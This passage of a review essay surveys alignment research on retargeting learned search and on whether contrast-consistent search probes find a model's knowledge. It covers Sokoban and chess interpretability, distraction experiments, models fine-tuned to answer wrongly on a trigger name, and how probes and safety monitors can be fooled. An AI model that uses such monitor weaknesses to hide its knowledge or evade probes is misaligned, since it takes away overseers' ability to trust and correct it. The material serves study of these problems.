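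They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to a human brain could easily retarget a person. Shah expected that they couldn't. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, since people take on arbitrary jobs all the time, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. That people take on jobs shows they can search for ways to reach a goal they are given, but not that they have one outermost goal that could be overwritten. Another researcher made this distinction in a comment on the 2025 update, suggesting that after a century of neuroscience it might be possible to make someone work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes, but that the person's ordinary values, which are spread messily across the whole mind, would then take over again.

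Another commenter on the original post worried that even if retargeting worked, a retargeted AI might serve human values less competently than its unmodified rivals pursue their own goals. The example was Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics that are only good for winning. If it were retargeted to have as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. One reply was that a highly specialized system isn't general enough to be the main danger. Another was that anyone with tools good enough for retargeting could probably retarget all the relevant systems, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

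### Planning inside game-playing networks

In 2022 there was little evidence relevant to this debate. Since then, researchers have found planning inside networks that nobody explicitly programmed to plan. The most detailed results come from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its activations contain a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. At the start of a level it sometimes paces in circles, which gives it extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds the plan. It stores the plan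 in "path channels", grids of numbers laid over the board, where a high value in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%. By changing the values in the channels for box movements, they made the network take a different action of their choice 86.3% of the time. They found similar structures in four more networks trained from different starting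 points.

This is good evidence that training can produce a process resembling search and that people can find and interfere with it, but weaker evidence that they can retarget it. The network reads the target squares from a picture of the board, so someone could presumably redirect its plans by editing its internal record of where the targets are. But the mechanism is built from the ways boxes move, and the published description includes no part that could take a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

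Studies of chess show more clearly what can go wrong. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search that people programmed. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They made a small change to each position, then copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into the network's processing of the original. Copying the square where a later move of the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's first move. Cutting a connection that carries information back from that square also had a large effect, and a probe could read the later move from the activations. The study did not test whether the network compares different lines, which one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding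 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

Yet the network does not always play the move that its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would produce if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared at a middle layer but the network played a different one (the same puzzle filter gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved). The look-ahead was working normally in these failures. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and later layers, which are biased towards safe play, replaced it, mostly with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

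These results support Shah's picture of search mixed with heuristics that can overrule it. Even if someone had retargeted Leela's look-ahead perfectly, the later layers could still have used the old goal to override its choices. But the results don't settle the question, because Wentworth predicts general-purpose search in systems that face a wide variety of problems, and each of these networks plays a single game with a fixed goal. Chess may also favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and Leela's network learned by imitating the choices of a programmed search. Jenner and colleagues caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models.

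### How the plan changed after 2022

Wentworth reviews his plan at the end of each year. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he describes retargeting as one example of a broader strategy of reading and writing a network's internal language, and says retargeting's "relatively strong assumptions" could probably be relaxed. He had previously expected to aim for human values, but in the update he leaves the choice of target open until experiments show which targets a network can naturally express. He now considers corrigibility a serious candidate.

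A commenter on the 2022 update worried that a natural concept could still be too vague to aim at. A model will learn what trees are, but different training data might change whether it counts a copse as full of trees, and whether an AI accidentally kills everyone could depend on a boundary like that. The reply was that natural abstractions are clusters of similar things, summarized by features such as their average and spread, and don't need sharp boundaries. The commenter answered that most of the risk still lies at the edges. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) makes the related point that a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. The worry seems especially serious for retargeting, because a powerful search looks for extreme cases, where a concept is often least well defined.

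*The Plan − 2023 Version* keeps retargeting as the last step but treats understanding abstraction as the main obstacle. Interpretability researchers often start by choosing a network's basic units, such as single neurons or directions in activation space. Wentworth calls this "choosing the ontology" and thinks it explains why the units so often seem to represent several unrelated things. The best units depend on the network and its environment, so researchers have to discover them. Choosing a unit because it is easy to measure is a guess, and a poor guess can make a network look hopelessly complicated. An approximate unit is good enough if the approximation holds everywhere, but not if it fails in some situations, because optimization tends to lead to those situations.

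Wentworth hopes for a theorem that identifies which structures in a trained network correspond to natural abstractions in the world. If general-purpose search turns out to be common, the theorem would remove the main obstacle to retargeting. Even if such search isn't common, the theorem would make interpretability much more powerful.

Progress on the plan has been slower than Wentworth hoped. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor based on natural latents, their mathematical account of which information about a system makes a good summary. The editor did not work very well, and because the attempt taught them little, they came to regard it as a major mistake. Wentworth had once given the plan better than even odds of working in time, but by December 2024 put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. The plan in the 2025 update still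 ends with retargeting, but the update calls how networks represent their environment a "wide open" question. Almost all the work in these updates is about concepts, so the strongest evidence on the plan's other assumption has come from the researchers studying games.

### What a truth direction could add

The idea of using a truth direction in retargeting is inferred from how the two methods work, and Wentworth does not claim it himself. The most plausible use is in the first step. The 2023 version describes checking that a network's concept, once translated into words, matches what people understand by those words as an "extremely central subproblem". A reliable truth direction would provide one such check.

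Suppose researchers think they have found a model's concept of the diamond being safe in Christiano and colleagues' vault. They could run the model on many scenarios and compare the candidate concept's activity with the truth probe's output for the sentence "The diamond is still in the vault". If the concept stays active in scenarios where the probe classifies the sentence as false, it may represent the diamond *looking* safe. The check would be most useful in scenarios where the camera footage misleads people.

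But the check only shows that the concept agrees with the model's understanding of an English sentence. For a sentence about diamonds, that understanding is probably close to what people mean. For "this is what the user would want", it could be wrong in the same way as the concept, and the check would miss the error. Researchers can also check only the scenarios they think of, and a retargeted search would find others.

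A truth direction would not help much with the other two steps. It could show that the model treats a sentence as true, but not where or how the model makes plans. Researchers could test sentences about the model's own workings, but a model can plan without representing any facts about how it plans. A truth direction also does not provide a goal. A search could aim to make the probe mark "The diamond is safe" as true, but people would have supplied that goal by choosing the sentence. The search could also achieve the goal by finding plans that fool the probe, the same weakness under optimization that Burns conceded.

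The criticism about choosing the ontology also applies to CCS, because it assumes that truth lies along a direction. If a network represents truth in some other form, CCS may still return a direction with a low loss, as in the example of three unrelated facts.

Wentworth's plan requires much more from interpretability than Burns's, which requires finding and reading one feature. Wentworth needs to find a concept and a search, understand both well enough to connect them, and be sure that nothing else in the network overrides the result. Burns's plan is also less vulnerable to Shah's second objection, because even a fairly unreliable truth probe might expose some lies, while pointing a search at roughly the right concept could be worse than leaving it alone.

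Wentworth's plan would do more than Burns's if it worked. Burns's probe would read a model's beliefs but leave any harmful goals in place, and people would still have to ask the right questions and act on the answers. Burns also has to assume that the model doesn't hide its representations. Successful retargeting would remove the motive for hiding them, provided it happened before the model could resist.

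## Whether contrast-consistent search finds knowledge

Burns's plan needs a probe that reads a model's beliefs, and Wentworth's could use one as a check. Contrast-consistent search provides such a probe only if the feature it finds is the model's knowledge. High accuracy doesn't show that it is, because a probe can classify statements well by using another feature that usually agrees with the truth. High accuracy also doesn't show that the probe works because of the consistency loss.

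### How well the probes classify

For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. In the result most favourable to CCS, one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each. CCS had apparently found something the datasets share, rather than something different in each.

Yet the probes' answers were often inconsistent. On questions outside the training set, the loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, which a probe can get by answering 0.4 to everything. Many probes rated both halves of a contrast pair as true, or both as false. They still classified well because they were usually more extreme about the half they got right. A CCS co-author replied that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that a method without labels can always train on the questions people want answered. That is a reasonable defence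 of using CCS to sort statements, but it doesn't support the argument that consistency identifies truth, since a probe with a thousand or more weights can fit a few hundred pairs almost regardless of their meaning.

Roger also checked whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger trained 20 probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the original direction lowered accuracy from about 92% to 91%. Combinations of these probes often work too, so Roger estimated that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, compared with Burns's guess of one to three.

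The co-author thought this overstated the problem. Many planes can separate two distant clusters of points in a high-dimensional space, and if 20 probes sort statements the same way, they amount to one feature. Another of Roger's results fits this reading. Removing the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one cut the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. But the 20-probe experiment didn't measure how often the probes disagree, so we can't tell from it whether they found 20 features or one.

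Accuracy also depended on the model and the data. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J's last layer, though not on UnifiedQA, and a supervised probe still worked after the same change. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points. Accuracy was 99% or higher on simple statements about cities, numbers and translations. It averaged 71% on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the 30 runs, and was close to chance on two other datasets.

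### What the loss contributes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It can be used as an alternative to CCS by subtracting the activations of each "No" version from those of its "Yes" version and taking the main direction of variation among the differences. This involves no probabilities and no consistency loss. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons pointed out in May 2023 that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original paper's results. Average accuracy was 69.2% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS. Measured as improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, PCA achieves about nine-tenths of what CCS does. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance.

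The two methods are more alike than they look. Suppose *X* and *Y* are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* sets out, the variance that PCA maximizes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when both versions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the versions lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore rewards much the same thing as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Emmons's point shows that CCS's loss adds little to a standard technique, not that consistency is useless.

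Schouten and Bloem tested the loss more directly by training probes with one of its terms at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

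Burns and colleagues included the confidence term only to rule out a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem ruled that probe out in other ways, for example by fixing the length of the weight vector, but the consistency term alone still did badly. They attribute this to consistency being easy to achieve along a direction in which activations hardly vary, because both versions then score close to 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and people build contrast pairs so that the answer is one of the things that varies most. They argue that the probe needs a direction along which the two versions cancel out well relative to the overall variation. They found such directions by solving an equation instead of training a probe, which matched CCS where CCS was reliable and removed the dependence on a random starting point.

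### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

The case for CCS as a way of finding knowledge was that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't make this distinction. Their construction works for any yes-or-no property of a question:

1. Choose a property, such as whether the question begins with "Is".
2. If a question has the property, give its "Yes" version a probability of 1 and its "No" version 0.
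3. If it lacks the property, give the "Yes" version 0 and the "No" version 1.

| Question | Begins with "Is"? | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is ice cold? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities in each pair add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe gets the best possible score even though its answers depend only on how each question begins.

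Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem applies to any starting probe. The proof constructs a new probe by replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves wherever the original probe's answer differs from the arbitrarily chosen property. For example, a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 0.1 above one to 0.1 below, so the squared penalty stays the same, and the symmetric confidence term doesn't change either. The new probe classifies questions by the chosen property and has exactly the same loss as the original.

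Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a weighted sum of activations can express them or that training would find them. There is no obvious reason for a model to devote a direction in its activations to how questions begin. CCS might therefore still find truth in practice, but only because of how models happen to represent information and which probes training happens to find. This has to be tested experimentally.

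### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two versions of T5, training 50 probes from different starting points for each setting. In the simplest test, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of prompts about the sentiment of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and another clustering method on sentiment fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the information about sentiment was still there. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, though some of its CCS probes also distinguished the two words.

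Another test replaced the random words with a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-trained T5, this was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

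In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, but didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while classifying other topics well. PCA mostly gave the right answer. Simple changes of wording also affected the probes. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made them more accurate on questions designed to attract common misconceptions. These experiments are much of why Farquhar and colleagues were so confident that CCS wouldn't directly help with alignment.

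The result with random words puzzled a commenter on the accompanying forum post. "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe that detects it should give both halves a probability near 1, and the consistency loss would be very high. How could training on that loss produce such a probe? The reply was that the probe detects a combination of the word and the label:

| Label | Added word | Probe's output |
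|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

Each pair now adds up to one, so the loss is low, and the averaged answer is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". This is the theorem's construction with the added word as the property. The combination is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A linear probe can read it only if the model represents the XOR along its own direction, and the commenter found it surprising that models would do this in general. The reply suggested that XORs may be especially useful here, because whether "Yes" is the correct label is itself a combination of the label and the question's answer, but it did not claim that models always represent XORs this way. This also makes the problem hard to fix, because subtracting averages removes the label but not its combinations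 with other features, and CCS is meant to find the combination of the label and the true answer.

Another commenter objected that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, has no knowledge of its own apart from that of the people it simulates. If so, these experiments can't show that CCS misses a model's own knowledge, but they still show that CCS can miss a plain fact about a film review that a supervised probe finds in the same activations.

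Schouten and Bloem later found a naturally occurring distraction in COPA, a dataset from the original CCS paper in which the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. On Llama-2-7b, the strongest contrasting direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it separated the answer that the guests "went hungry" from the answer that they "were gracious". The second-strongest direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had already reported in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. They argued, in Farquhar and colleagues' summary, that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

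In a retrospective review on LessWrong in January 2024, a reviewer argued that the CCS paper had overstated its results and that CCS in its original form didn't look promising. The reviewer still thought the paper had made a significant contribution by trying something simple on a problem that many people considered hopeless, and praised Burns's post for being more careful than the paper. Another researcher replied that many people had greatly overrated the experiments, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked.

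### Removing the distractions

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues try to repair the normalization. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel out both the label and the truth and leave whatever the halves share, such as an added word. They cluster the pairs by these averages, then subtract the mean "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. All the "Banana" pairs should end up in the same cluster, so the subtraction also removes the combination of label and word.

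When the prompts included random words, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS on the language model Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe got 94%. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77%. These improvements are some evidence for the XOR explanation. However, clustering made no real difference to how sensitive CCS was to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS without clustering scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. With clustering, it scored 65% and 76%.

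The replication also found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, few CCS probes predicted Alice's stated opinion, although most no longer predicted the review's sentiment. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with Alice's dislike of companies on any of the three models they tried. The experiments show that distractions can make CCS fail, but how often they do varies between models.

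### Labels from easy questions

Another response was to stop avoiding labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on 12 tasks to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Because the researchers know both the correct answer and what each model will output, they can test which of the two a probe follows.

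They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). They then measured how much of the gap between two baselines each probe recovered. The low baseline was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the high baseline was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, a supervised probe. It recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that labels on easy questions can be enough to train a probe that finds the right answer.

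In the harder test, CCS and PCA each recovered 54%. Those figures come from training on Alice's easy questions, which is not the methods' intended use. An unsupervised method should be able to train on everything, including the hard questions and Bob's prompts, but doing that cut CCS to 15% and PCA to 36%. Mallen and colleagues write that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". An advantage of CCS and PCA is that they rarely switched to following the model's output. Supervised probes sometimes did so in later layers, so they needed a careful choice of layer.

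The models' quirk was very simple. A single name triggered the errors, and fine-tuning had taught the models exactly when to make them. A model that deceives people strategically may not represent its knowledge in a form so easy to find. The approach also relies on generalization from easy questions to hard ones, which CCS was supposed to avoid.

### Labels that the model finds coherent

Wen and colleagues kept the aim of working without labels but stopped reading activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a set of labels partly by logical consistency, so that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. The rest of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how likely the model finds each label after seeing all the others:

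$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the rest of the labelled dataset. Because there are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, ICM labels examples one at a time and keeps or rejects each new label based on how it changes the score.

This worked much better than CCS. Besides the results on mathematics and misconceptions mentioned earlier, ICM matched fine-tuning on a dataset's own labels at judging helpfulness, and it beat crowdworkers' labels on all three tasks. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another Claude model rated this assistant's answers higher than those of an assistant trained with human supervision.

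But ICM shares the main weakness of CCS. It finds a concept that is coherent and prominent in the model, but that concept need not be truth. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a person happens to prefer poems about the sun, and ICM does no better than chance because it has no way to discover this preference. ICM also can't handle long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit in the model's context at once. And because it changes a model's outputs instead of reading its representations, it is less suited to detecting when a model's outputs contradict its knowledge.

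### Tests with harder data

These methods succeeded on fairly convenient datasets. Canavan and colleagues built less convenient ones, including the mixture of mathematics and politics described earlier. They tested CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and a method related to ICM that uses less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples. They did not test ICM itself or any other method that fine-tunes the model.

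Most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt had a character agree with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent in the model. The failure was more serious with real political statements. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

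Unbalanced data also caused problems. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had earlier pointed out that the original CCS experiments all used training sets in which the two answers were correct about equally often. If "Yes" is correct for every question in the training set, subtracting the average of the "Yes" versions may remove information about truth along with the label. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA performed much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct but, strangely, about as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

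Balance matters in practice because most of the activity a safety monitor checks is harmless. In a test on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. Only the probe trained on easy labelled questions (which number is larger) scored above 0.75 AUROC. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

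They also tried combining the CCS loss with labels from easy questions, and taking a weighted vote among up to 256 probes. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers could measure these failures only because they had the correct answers. In real use, without those answers, a probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.
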